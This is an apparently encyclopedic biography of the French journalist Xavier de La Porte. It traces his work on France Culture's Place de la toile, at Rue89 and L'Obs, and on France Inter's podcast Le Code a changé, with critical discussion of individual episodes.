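# Xavier de La Porte: a career from France Culture to France Inter's Le Code a changé

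## Education, first book and Place de la toile on France Culture

Xavier de La Porte is a French journalist who has covered the internet and digital technology for public radio and the press since the late 2000s. He is best known for Place de la toile, a weekly programme about the web on the radio station France Culture, and Le Code a changé ("the code has changed"), a podcast about how digital technology alters ordinary life. He has made the podcast for another station, France Inter, since 2020. He has also written morning radio columns, been editor-in-chief of the news site Rue89 and worked on the ideas pages of the weekly magazine L'Obs.

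France Culture and France Inter both belong to Radio France, the French public radio company, which also runs franceinfo, France Musique, Fip, ici and Mouv' (Radio France, 2025). France Culture covers ideas, arts and scholarship. Its 2012-13 season was to include an hour of science every day, a weekly programme on medicine and a Sunday hour on the classics of philosophy (France Culture, 2012). France Culture (2024) reported nearly 2 million daily listeners and the second-highest podcast listening of any French station. France Inter is a general-interest station with a much larger audience. When its director, Adèle Van Reeth, introduced the new season, she listed public debate, culture, accessible knowledge and having fun together among its purposes (France Inter, 2025).

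De La Porte's job title at both stations, producer (*producteur*), refers in French radio to the person who thinks up a programme and usually presents it. The role is closer to an author's than to a technician's or a manager's. Emmanuel Laurentin, for instance, created the history programme La Fabrique de l'histoire in 1999 and was its producer, according to the Collège de France's page on him. The director (*réalisateur*) has a separate credit. For a France Culture series on Karl Marx, Radio France credited the production to Christine Lecerf, a specialist in German literature and a newspaper critic, and the direction to Franck Lilin.

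Two short biographies of de La Porte mention neither his studies nor any radio work before France Culture. One is on the page *Xavier de La Porte* by IRCAM, the Paris institute for music and acoustics. His publisher, C&F éditions, printed the other in *Retour d'utopie* (2023), by Alexandre, Cazals and colleagues.

### The book on football

De La Porte wrote about football before he turned to the internet, publishing a work on the history of the game in 2006. *Amour, gloire et crampons* (Poiraud and Teboul, 2007), a short sociology of the sport, opens by drawing on that work. Its foreword cites de La Porte by name and year, without a title, for a story about the game's rules and a very large claim about the effect of one of them.

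In late 1863, representatives of eleven schools and clubs held a series of meetings at the Freemason's Tavern in London. They met because they all played versions of a game in which two teams tried to get a ball into a space at the other's end, and no two versions quite agreed. At the last meeting, they signed the statutes of the Football Association. The game they agreed on had no fixed number of players, no goalkeeper, no set length of play and no standard pitch. Still, commentators tend to date its change from a pastime to a sport from that day.

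Poiraud and Teboul trace the quarrel back to Cambridge in 1848, where former pupils of the leading English schools tried to write common rules for a game whose violence the authorities had forbidden. One custom was "hacking", a vicious kind of trip. The minority came from Rugby School, where, as the story goes, a pupil called William Webb Ellis had picked up the ball in 1823 and run with it into the opposing side's territory. Rugby had since made this a rule, but still called the game football. The majority, from Eton, Harrow and Winchester, forbade carrying the ball. After more than seven hours of argument, they produced the Cambridge Rules, which settled little. Nobody could be sure what football was for another fifteen years, until the players had to choose in 1863.

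De La Porte claims that by choosing the foot, the majority "put an end to two thousand years" of man's representation of himself. Poiraud and Teboul do not explain the line, but it probably refers to the hand. In *Parts of Animals*, Aristotle tied human intelligence to the hand, the tool that can take up every other tool, and many European thinkers followed him. On that reading, a game that forbids adults to use their hands takes away what was supposed to make them human and requires them to be skilful with their clumsier feet.

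Poiraud and Teboul then take a more sociological view, arguing that by banning the use of hands for most of the game, the founders unknowingly created a sport that inclines its players to master their violent impulses. They end with a quotation, apparently also from de La Porte, saying that everything football has become follows logically from that first ban. Their argument resembles the work of Norbert Elias and Eric Dunning, who explained modern sport by the growth of self-restraint. Poiraud and Teboul credit the two with winning football a proper place in academic research.

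The early rules support this argument only in part. The ban on carrying the ball did separate football from rugby, but the Football Association's first laws, of December 1863, still let a player catch the ball cleanly and claim a free kick, so handling disappeared gradually. The claim about violence is weaker. The same laws banned hacking, or kicking an opponent's shins, in a separate clause, and the Rugby Football Union also banned it when it was founded in 1871, while still allowing players to handle the ball. That suggests players learned restraint more from rules against violence, and from the wider changes in manners that Elias described, than from the choice of the foot. The claim about how people picture themselves doesn't depend on this evidence and is harder to test. It is best read as an essayist's conjecture, though a good one.

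De La Porte takes a football rule so familiar that nobody thinks about it, finds the moment when it could have been decided differently, and asks how it affected the people who lived under it. The same approach can be applied to much of the internet.

### A programme about consequences

The title Place de la toile is a pun on *toile* ("web") and the Place de l'Étoile, a roundabout in Paris. *Propositions de podcasts* (2012), a list of recommended podcasts from the Académie de Nantes, a regional education authority, includes a description of the programme that is probably the station's own. According to this description, the programme would focus less on the technical side of the digital revolution than on its consequences for information and the media, the ties between people "and finally, the organisation of our lives". Each week it would review what was known, dwell on the main concepts,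 meet the people involved and discuss the economics, politics and philosophy of the change.

Neither IRCAM nor C&F says when the programme began, when de La Porte joined it, or when or why it ended. The station's presentation of the programme contains a clue to the start date. Its writer places the digital revolution in its "adolescence", seventeen years after the birth of the internet and nearly fifteen after the first browser. The internet is much older, so the writer must mean the web, which dates from 1990-91. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, came out in 1993. Counting forward from these dates gives 2007 or 2008. If the text was written for the launch, as such texts usually are, the programme began around then.

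Place de la toile seems to have been hard to classify. The Académie de Nantes listed it under "audiovisual and multimedia", between two programmes about cinema, while France Culture's own website filed it under "societies". The second label fits the programme's presentation better, since that focused on the consequences of machines for society.

### Logic and finance on a Friday morning

The best-documented edition of *Place de la toile* aired on Friday 12 March 2010, in the programme's slot from 11 to 12. De La Porte's guest was Giuseppe Longo, a logician and philosopher of science who was a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and worked in the computer science department of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The programme's web page for that day, de La Porte's *Internet, logique et finance* (2010), survives in a copy from Longo's computer, made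 a week after the broadcast. The copy includes the subject, the listeners' comments and some of the programme's replies, but no summary of Longo's argument.

Longo's published essays from those years suggest how the three words in the title might be connected. A digital computer works in separate steps and returns the same result whenever it runs the same program on the same data. Many natural processes do not behave like that. In the weather, a difference too small for anyone to measure can grow until it changes the outcome. Longo complained that people who spend their days with computers start to picture the world as a computer, and so expect it to be more predictable than it is. This could apply to finance, where banks had trusted their mathematical models up to the crash of 2008. It is a guess whether Longo made exactly this case on air.

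The listeners who wrote in were delighted. One had never imagined that anybody could connect the theory of knowledge, the internet, the foundations of mathematics and finance, and asked the programme to keep surprising its audience with teaching that made no concessions. This listener also remembered an earlier appearance "in this vein" by Bruno Latour, the sociologist of science. Another, who taught future economists and financiers, planned to play them Longo's talk, with his permission. A third recognised Longo as the teacher who had dazzled a summer school for doctoral students in the early 1990s. A historian hearing the programme for the first time found it too short.

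These comments come from a handful of people who liked the programme enough to write, and were kept on a page by a guest who liked it, so they are poor evidence of what the audience as a whole thought. The most informative lines are in the programme's own reply, signed "x" (presumably for Xavier), to the economics teacher. The writer tends to agree that difficult ideas belong on air, but finds it understandable that the programme's "theoretical turn" disconcerts some listeners, and calls it a "question de dosage", a matter of getting the dose right.

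The remark shows that the programme had recently turned towards theory. Regular listeners had noticed, and some had evidently not enjoyed it. The reply defends the change without calling those listeners lazy, and treats the problem as one of proportion. Theory will stay, but it is unclear how much of it listeners can take on a Friday morning.

The schedule on the same page lists pornography on the internet for the week after Longo, with the question of whether there was an aesthetic of amateurism. The Paris book fair is listed for 26 March, and data centres, the warehouses of computers that store and process what people do online, for 9 April. The entry for 16 April was still blank. The programme invited listeners to comment on these subjects in advance, so in principle they could influence the discussion.

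The presentation's idea of consequences helps explain this odd mix of Friday topics. The pornography programme was about how the look of images changes when anyone can make and publish them, which is a question of taste as much as of sex. The data centre topic brought in the physical side of a network that most people picture as having none. Only the titles of these later programmes are on record, which isn't enough to judge their quality.

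### The books and the tape recorder

De La Porte was interested in history as well as theory. In a short essay for the volume by Alexandre and colleagues, he explains why he considers Fred Turner's *Aux sources de l'utopie numérique*, published in French at the end of 2012, a classic book on the internet. Turner, a professor of communication at Stanford, follows Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a handbook for the back-to-the-land movement of the late 1960s, and later helped bring that world together with the makers of personal computers. Turner argues that hippie ideals and business were entangled from the start, contrary to the usual story that the ideals came first and business spoiled them. In his account, both owed a good deal to the research culture of the Cold War.

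De La Porte considers a classic to be a book that answers questions its author never meant to address. His example is his own rereading of Turner, to whom he returned to understand how Silicon Valley thinks about ecology. He expected to find what he needed in the pages on the *Catalog*. He found it there, along with passages he had forgotten on Brand's time at university and on the idea of the world as a set of interdependent ecosystems. The essay is a tribute, in a book from the house that publishes both Turner and de La Porte, so its warmth is no surprise. The praise is less interesting than his habit of going back to an old book when he faces a new problem.

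He also applied the programme's question to his own workplace, in an article on how computers had changed France Culture, which he called the most old-fashioned station of all. C&F published it in 2013 in *CultureNum*, a collection about digital culture. In a review also titled *CultureNum*, the network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2013) thought the article excellent and picked out two of its observations.

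The first concerns the Nagra, the portable tape recorder that radio reporters used to carry. When a reel ran out, the interview had to stop while the reporter changed it. This was a nuisance, but it gave both people a moment to think, which they lost when digital recorders made the interruption unnecessary. As in the football argument, but on a smaller scale, a minor detail of the equipment changed how people behaved without anyone deciding that it should.

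Second, search engines did not index sound. They could find the text on a programme's web page but not what was said on air, so even good radio was hard to find online. The page for the Longo edition, for example, has thanks from a half-time historian from Épinal and the promise of a programme on data centres, but nothing from the hour of argument that people were writing in about.

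## Morning columns, Rue89 and L'Obs

Scripted radio is easier to find later because the script can be posted online. Each week on Place de la toile, de La Porte took his listeners through an article from the press. In February 2011, a blog posted a machine translation of one of these readings, titled *Why literature speaks Does not the Internet?*

Laura Miller, an American literary critic, had published the article in the Guardian on 15 January. She was surprised at how few American novelists were trying to include the internet in their books. David Foster Wallace had noticed much the same thing about television in the 1990s. His essay "E Unibus Pluram" described writers who had grown up watching television and whose teachers told them to keep it out of their fiction, because serious work should be timeless and references to popular media would date it. Wallace pointed out that nobody objected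 to cars and electric light, which also date a story.

Miller then went through the ways novelists avoid the problem. The easiest is to write a historical novel, which is attractive because a good deal of plot depends on people not knowing something or not being able to reach each other. A character in 2011 needs a reason for not looking up an old lover, whereas in 1950 the two could lose touch for thirty years.

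This is a good observation, but historical novels are weak evidence for it. Novelists wrote about the past long before the internet existed, and they have many reasons to do so besides avoiding it. Some also addressed the problem directly. Gary Shteyngart's *Super Sad True Love Story*, published in 2010, is about people who carry devices that rank everyone in the room by attractiveness. Still, Miller's complaint was that such books were rare, and one or two exceptions don't refute that.

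The choice of article fits the programme's interest in consequences. Miller asked what happens to stories when the people in them can find out almost anything, while a more obvious item about books and the internet in early 2011 would have asked whether e-books would ruin publishers and bookshops. Presenting an article also made for different radio from the interview with Longo. De La Porte could give listeners an argument that somebody had already worked out, and tell them whose it was and where to find it, instead of drawing one out of a guest.

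### Columns for the morning programme

De La Porte also wrote columns for France Culture's *matinale*, according to IRCAM. A *matinale* is a French station's long breakfast programme of news and interviews, broadcast when radio has its biggest audience. A column (*chronique*) is a short, signed piece that the same person reads at a regular time.

A difficult subject is harder to explain in a morning column than in a weekly hour-long programme. A columnist usually has time for one example and one thought about it, with no guest to explain a hard idea a second time and no room for the long detours that had delighted Longo's admirers. Most breakfast listeners wanted the news, unlike the Friday audience of Place de la toile, who had some reason to want a programme about the web.

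IRCAM gives no titles or dates for the columns, so it is hard to judge how de La Porte handled this. Its biography places all his France Culture work before Rue89, but it covers his career in two sentences and may group his jobs by employer rather than by date. The columns could have run alongside Place de la toile, followed it, or continued after he started at Rue89.

### Editor-in-chief of Rue89

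Three journalists from the daily Libération, Pierre Haski, Pascal Riché and Laurent Mauriac, founded the news site Rue89 with Arnaud Aubron and Michel Lévy-Provençal. Libération was in crisis at the time, cutting jobs and losing experienced staff who chose to leave. Rue89 opened on 6 May 2007, the day of the second round of the presidential election. About a week later it published its first scoop, reporting that the Journal du Dimanche, a Sunday paper owned by a friend of the winning candidate, Nicolas Sarkozy, had dropped an article saying that Sarkozy's wife, Cécilia, had not voted in the second round. The story suited the new site because it showed that an independent newsroom could publish what an established one would not.

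The founders also wanted readers and outside specialists to contribute to the journalism alongside the professional staff. Several of them had kept blogs as foreign correspondents and had seen how much a well-informed reader could add. Rue89 was an example of a change that Place de la toile covered, in who produces the news.

Rue89 was independent until 2011, when the owner of Le Nouvel Observateur, the weekly now called Le Nouvel Obs, bought it. By March 2015 it had refocused on digital subjects. These changes turned a general news site that competed with newspapers into a specialist title inside a magazine group that already covered general news. Its web address now leads to a section of the magazine's site.

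De La Porte became editor-in-chief at some point in this history, though IRCAM doesn't give the dates. He probably arrived after the sale, since he was still writing about France Culture as an insider in a book published in 2013. A site devoted to digital subjects would have suited him. He may have led the change of focus, or the owners may have picked him because they had already decided on it.

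His work as editor-in-chief was less personal than a radio producer's. An editor-in-chief spends much of the day on other people's articles, deciding which to commission, which to hold back, and what to put at the top of the page. His own influence on what the site published is therefore hard to identify, even with a complete set of its articles.

### The ideas pages of L'Obs

He moved from Rue89 to the ideas pages of L'Obs, the name Le Nouvel Observateur used for several years. The two titles had the same owner, so this was probably more a move within the company than a fresh start. The magazine has long published intellectuals on current events. Michel Foucault wrote about the Iranian revolution for it in 1978, and it published Jean-Paul Sartre's last interviews in 1980. Its ideas pages continue that tradition with interviews and essays on current debates among scholars and writers.

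The ideas section of L'Obs gave de La Porte a wider range of subjects than Rue89. Rue89 covered digital subjects, so its articles needed some connection with technology, while the ideas section of a general magazine can publish a philosopher or a historian on almost anything. IRCAM doesn't name any of the pieces he wrote for the section, so it is unclear how much he used this freedom.

He continued to cover the internet. By April 2020 he was presenting France Inter's podcast Le Code a changé, whose episodes include *Mark Zuckerberg est-il un génie ?* (2020). IRCAM's undated biography lists the podcast and L'Obs as concurrent jobs and credits him with fifteen years of work on digital subjects. If that count starts with Place de la toile, in about 2007 or 2008, he was still at L'Obs in 2022 or 2023. It is uncertain whether he writes there now.

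## Le Code a changé on France Inter since 2020

With Le Code a changé, de La Porte brought roughly the same subjects as Place de la toile to a general-interest station. The month of the podcast's launch in 2020 and the subjects of the first episodes are not on record.

An early description of the podcast, which the French web-hosting association Deuxfleurs reproduces, consists mostly of questions. They include how and why the podcast is about digital technology, and in what way "all these technologies" change anything in our lives. De La Porte and his guests would discuss that last question. The wording allows for the answer that a given technology has changed very little, which is unusual in publicity for a technology programme. Rephonic's June 2026 directory entry, *Le code a changé*, has a later and more conventional description, in which he explores the impact of digital technology on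 our lives.

De La Porte does not seem to have explained the title in public. *Code* is the French word for what programmers write, and also for a set of rules, as in the highway code. The title, "the code has changed", can therefore mean that the software has changed or that the rules of ordinary life have. It may also remind French listeners of the door codes used at many Paris apartment buildings, which hosts have to update their dinner guests about when they change. The phrase suits a podcast about people who find that something they knew how to do no longer works. Danièle Thompson also used it as the title of a 2009 film comedy about a dinner party.

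### Testing hypotheses on Mark Zuckerberg

The episode on Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, which France Inter released in April 2020, is a good example of how de La Porte builds a programme. It lasts 28 minutes and is the first of two about Facebook. He leaves the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the dangers to democracy for the second. He opens the first alone, saying that every time he watches Zuckerberg speak, he wonders what is really in the man's head. He describes the stiff back, the unblinking eyes and the Roman emperor's haircut, and remarks that Zuckerberg never says anything very interesting. Yet Zuckerberg turned Facebook into a company worth 600 billion dollars, with 2.4 billion users.

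De La Porte waits until then to bring in his guest, Julien Le Bot, a journalist who had published *Dans la tête de Mark Zuckerberg* ("inside Mark Zuckerberg's head") the previous November. Le Bot had read the biographies and investigations, gone through the congressional hearings and combed Zuckerberg's Facebook page. De La Porte says he would never have had the courage to do that. He gives himself the part he enjoys, coming up with hypotheses and seeing whether the expert will accept them.

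De La Porte starts with Zuckerberg's father, arguing that America worships its founding fathers and that anyone studying an American myth should therefore look at the father first. Le Bot explains that Zuckerberg's father, a dentist, wanted to put his patients' files on a computer and involved his son in building "ZuckNet", a network that linked the family's machines to those of the practice. De La Porte concludes that the son inherited the belief that computing is a solution, and adds that critics of Silicon Valley call this "solutionism". The theory about American fathers is more of a joke than an argument, and the ZuckNet story doesn't depend on it.

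De La Porte's next idea is less successful. He asks whether Zuckerberg has a peculiar kind of genius, and mentions a rumour in Silicon Valley that he had Asperger's syndrome. Le Bot doesn't believe it, though he admits that nobody has a definitive source. De La Porte tells the audience that his guest has rejected the hypothesis and moves on. It is useful for listeners to hear the presenter get this wrong, because many of them will have had the same idea.

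He then points out that Zuckerberg chose to study crowd psychology at Harvard rather than computing. Le Bot thinks this shows a long-standing interest in how people and machines interact, and cites Synapse, an early program that recommended music. De La Porte is impressed, and adds that Microsoft had offered a million dollars for it. This is probably the weakest part of the episode's argument. Le Bot says Zuckerberg was about twenty when he made Synapse, but the usual accounts date it to his last years at school, and describe a program that learned from one listener's habits rather than from a crowd. Synapse shows an early interest in predicting what people like, but not much of a theory about crowds.

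De La Porte objects that it is hard to see how Facemash, which Zuckerberg made after Synapse, was supposed to improve the world. Zuckerberg coded the site in his room at Harvard, using photographs he obtained by hacking the university's networks. Visitors saw two women students side by side and chose the sexier one. Le Bot replies that the psychology of crowds isn't only about noble things, and that Zuckerberg was testing what makes people want to interact. De La Porte compares this testing to the way programmers work, by trial and error until something runs.

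Harvard punished Zuckerberg, who more or less apologised. De La Porte says Zuckerberg has used the same method ever since, doing the damage and then explaining that he never intended it. The launch of Facebook's news feed in 2006 gives this claim some support. Hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups, and Zuckerberg wrote "We really messed this one up", added some privacy settings and kept the feed.

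The two men then turn to the site itself. The Facebook, as Zuckerberg first called it, had 650 members after four days and 30,000 after two months. Le Bot says it grew because Harvard students had been saying they wanted an online version of the printed album of faces the university gave them every year, and because Zuckerberg kept the site exclusive. He opened it one university at a time, so having an account became a mark of status. De La Porte remarks that everyone has completely forgotten that Facebook used to be cool.

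Halfway through, de La Porte digresses when Le Bot mentions the Zuckerberg Files, an archive of nearly everything Zuckerberg has said in public, created by the American academic Michael Zimmer. De La Porte explores it and finds *Order of Magnitude*, a video of about fifty minutes by the artist Benjamin Grosser that consists of Zuckerberg saying "more", "grow" and numbers. De La Porte says he could watch it in a loop and is sure that it contains some truth about the man. The digression is delightful radio but poor evidence, because Grosser chose which words to keep and most chief executives talk a great deal about growth.

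The most important exchange is about data. Le Bot says that Zuckerberg watched what users did and used the accumulated data to design new features. He saw, for instance, that people kept visiting each other's profiles to look for changes, so he built the news feed to show them those changes. De La Porte calls this idea luminous. He takes it to mean that Facebook watched its users from the start mainly to give them what they wanted, and that the advertising business was an addition to this.

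That is kinder to Facebook than Le Bot's preceding claim that Zuckerberg designed each feature to make people want to come back. People can want to return to a site without getting what they want from it. The protests of 2006 suggest the same. Le Bot sees a paradox in users who were happy to look at their neighbours' profiles but furious when Facebook made the looking visible, but this is not very paradoxical. A person can be content for friends to find a piece of news on her page and still not want the site to announce it to all of them at once, and data on clicks records only the first of these preferences.

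Le Bot answers the question in the title by saying that if Zuckerberg has a genius, it is for designing networks the way an architect designs buildings.

### Machines that read feelings

By June 2026, the latest episodes included a long interview with Alexandra Pregent, a postdoctoral researcher from Quebec at the University of Paris-Saclay. She studies emotion recognition, the use of AI to work out what a person is feeling. Rephonic lists the interview in three parts, of 32, 21 and 15 minutes. The first is about emotion recognition systems and the second is about the data behind them. In the third, the two speakers consider whether the real upheaval might lie somewhere other than in AI's ability to read our emotions. The published summaries don't include either speaker's conclusions.

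The subject suits that order. An emotion recognition system takes a signal from a person, such as a face on camera or a voice on the telephone, and returns a label, such as "angry". Developers usually build one by collecting thousands of examples, paying people to label each with an emotion, and training a model to reproduce the labels. The model therefore learns what the labellers saw in a face, which may not be what the person felt. If the labellers were wrong, the model copies their mistakes, and it can still score very well on a test that uses the same kind of labels.

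This is why the data deserves its own episode. Many of these systems rely on the work of Paul Ekman, an American psychologist who argued that a few basic emotions produce the same facial expressions everywhere. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and found a much weaker link between emotions and expressions. Angry people scowled only about 30 percent of the time, and people also scowled for other reasons, such as concentrating. A system that treats a scowl as anger will therefore miss most angry people and mislabel some who aren't angry. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes.

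One possible answer to the question in the third part is that such a system can change people's behaviour even if it doesn't work. If an employer scores call-centre staff on how cheerful they sound, they have a reason to sound cheerful whether or not the scores mean anything. This is a guess at what Pregent and de La Porte discussed, but it would fit de La Porte's observation about the Nagra tape recorder.

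The AI subjects De La Porte is known to have covered are existing uses, such as emotion recognition, machine translation and video surveillance. His coverage doesn't amount to a position on AI in general, and he has made no known public statement about whether people can keep control of much more capable AI or about the safety work of the companies developing it. Most of the podcast is available only as audio, so he may have discussed these questions on air.

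### A residence permit and a website

The podcast also covers technology that doesn't involve AI. In a 25-minute episode from about the same time as the Pregent series, de La Porte talks with Joël Werba, a lawyer, about the Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France, the online platform where foreign residents apply for and renew their permits. According to Rephonic, the platform faces growing criticism, and Werba draws on his own experience to illustrate the obstacles its users face.

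A fault on this website can do much more harm than a fault on most others. A foreigner whose permit expires while the application is stuck may be unable to prove the right to work, and an employer who sees an expired document may not wait for the site to be fixed. At a counter, an official could at least look at the papers and stamp something. In December 2024 the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, reported that the platform was violating users' rights on a massive scale.

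Waag's *Le code a changé (France Inter)*, a short guide by an Amsterdam institute for technology and society, recommends the podcast particularly for this kind of episode. Its intended readers seem to be people who help clients deal with public services. The guide's main lesson is that moving a service online is a social and political process, with winners and losers, as well as a technical one. Most French listeners can easily overlook the losers in this case because citizens never have to use the platform. A lawyer who sees the failures every week is a sensible guest, but because people whose renewals go smoothly don't hire lawyers, he is likely to see the worst cases.

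### Ten short films for ARTE

De La Porte's podcast also has a screen version on ARTE, the Franco-German public broadcaster. It consists of ten documentaries of 13 to 19 minutes each, in two sets of five. ARTE offers it in several languages, and the English title, *The Digital World and Us*, does not keep the pun.

ARTE gives no release date for either set. The more recent one must be later than July 2024, because it includes a film about a computer failure that month, and ARTE still described it as new in October 2026. The older set includes *Tous notés*, on why we now have to rate every product and service. The podcast had already covered this in the episode *Pourquoi s'est-on mis à tout noter ?* ("why did we start rating everything?"), which has an entry dated 3 January 2021 in *Conférence*, a list of transcripts by April, a French association that promotes free software. The film probably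 grew out of the episode.

The other subjects in the older set are machine translation, sports data, conspiracy theories about nanoparticles, and a disused pylon, worth five million euros, in a Belgian field. The pylon is the best example of de La Porte's taste for objects. It is presumably the tower at Houtem, near the coast, which a trading firm bought at auction in the early 2010s. Firms that trade by computer compete over thousandths of a second, and a microwave signal travels faster through the air than light does through a glass cable. A tall mast on the straight line between London and Frankfurt was therefore worth far more to them than to anybody else. The tower is an easier introduction to the internet and finance than the foundations of mathematics, which de La Porte had used to discuss the subject with Longo in 2010.

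The newer films deal more with power. One is about Lieusaint, a town south-east of Paris, and the navigation app Waze. Such an app can save drivers a few minutes by sending them off a crowded main road and through a residential street, which brings traffic to the residents without the town being consulted. Another is about the AI-assisted video surveillance that France tested at the 2024 Olympics. The law behind the test let software flag events such as an abandoned bag or a dangerous crowd, but did not allow facial recognition. ARTE presents the film as a question about the balance between security and freedom.

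*Le grand méchant bug* ("the big bad bug") is about CrowdStrike, an American security company whose faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. One update could do this because so many organisations had installed the same security software. A fourth film is about whether design software is making cities look alike. The last, *Quel cyborg êtes-vous ?* ("which cyborg are you?"), is about the merging of bodies and machines, and suggests that with AI this may happen through language. That is a fresh idea, since people usually imagine a cyborg with a metal arm, and it is the closest the ten films come to chatbots.

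### Audience and complaints

The podcast had passed 6 million downloads since its launch, according to its description on Rephonic in June 2026. Rephonic counted 66 episodes, which would mean about 90,000 downloads each. The true average may be lower, because the description gives Radio France's site as the place to find the complete series, which may include episodes that Rephonic did not count. The podcast ranked first in France among technology news shows on Apple Podcasts, 21st in news and 161st overall.

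These are good figures for a specialist programme but modest ones for France Inter. Radio France's *France Inter, radio la plus podcastée de France avec 50 millions d’écoutes* (2026) reported 50 million on-demand listens for the station in January 2026. *Affaires sensibles*, a daily programme presented by Fabrice Drouelle, accounted for 7.8 million of them, more in one month than the figure de La Porte's podcast advertised for six years. Listens and downloads are slightly different measures, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. The station has still kept the podcast going, and France Inter (2025) listed it among those returning with new seasons in 2025-26. No announcement of a 2026-27 season has been found.

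Le Code a changé had an average listener rating of 4.8 out of 5 in June 2026, from about 1,400 ratings, though people who dislike a podcast mostly stop listening without rating it. One reviewer found it gripping and good at explaining what is at stake in new technology. Waag considers it one of the most accessible French-language podcasts on technology and society.

The complaints are mostly about de La Porte himself. One listener accused him of self-absorbed tirades about how he had thought up each episode, and believed they covered for a lack of knowledge and research. Another gave the podcast four stars but said de La Porte confuses an editorial with an interview. This reviewer found it strange, and not very hospitable, to invite someone and then talk more than they do, and made the same criticism of Guillaume Erner, who presents France Culture's morning programme.

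The second complaint is accurate for at least the Zuckerberg episode, in which de La Porte speaks somewhat more than Le Bot for most of the time. Much of what he says is useful. He explains who David Fincher is when Le Bot refers to Fincher's film about Facebook without introducing it, and he repeats a difficult point in plainer words before going on, which helps a general audience follow a specialist for half an hour. But when the plainer words change the meaning, as they did with Facebook's data, Le Bot doesn't get a chance to correct them. The charge of ignorance is harder to sustain, because de La Porte announces that his guest has done the reading and lets the guest refute a hypothesis on air.

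De La Porte is not known to have replied to any of this, and no press review of the podcast has turned up. One five-star reviewer asked why the programme published part one of a series after part three.
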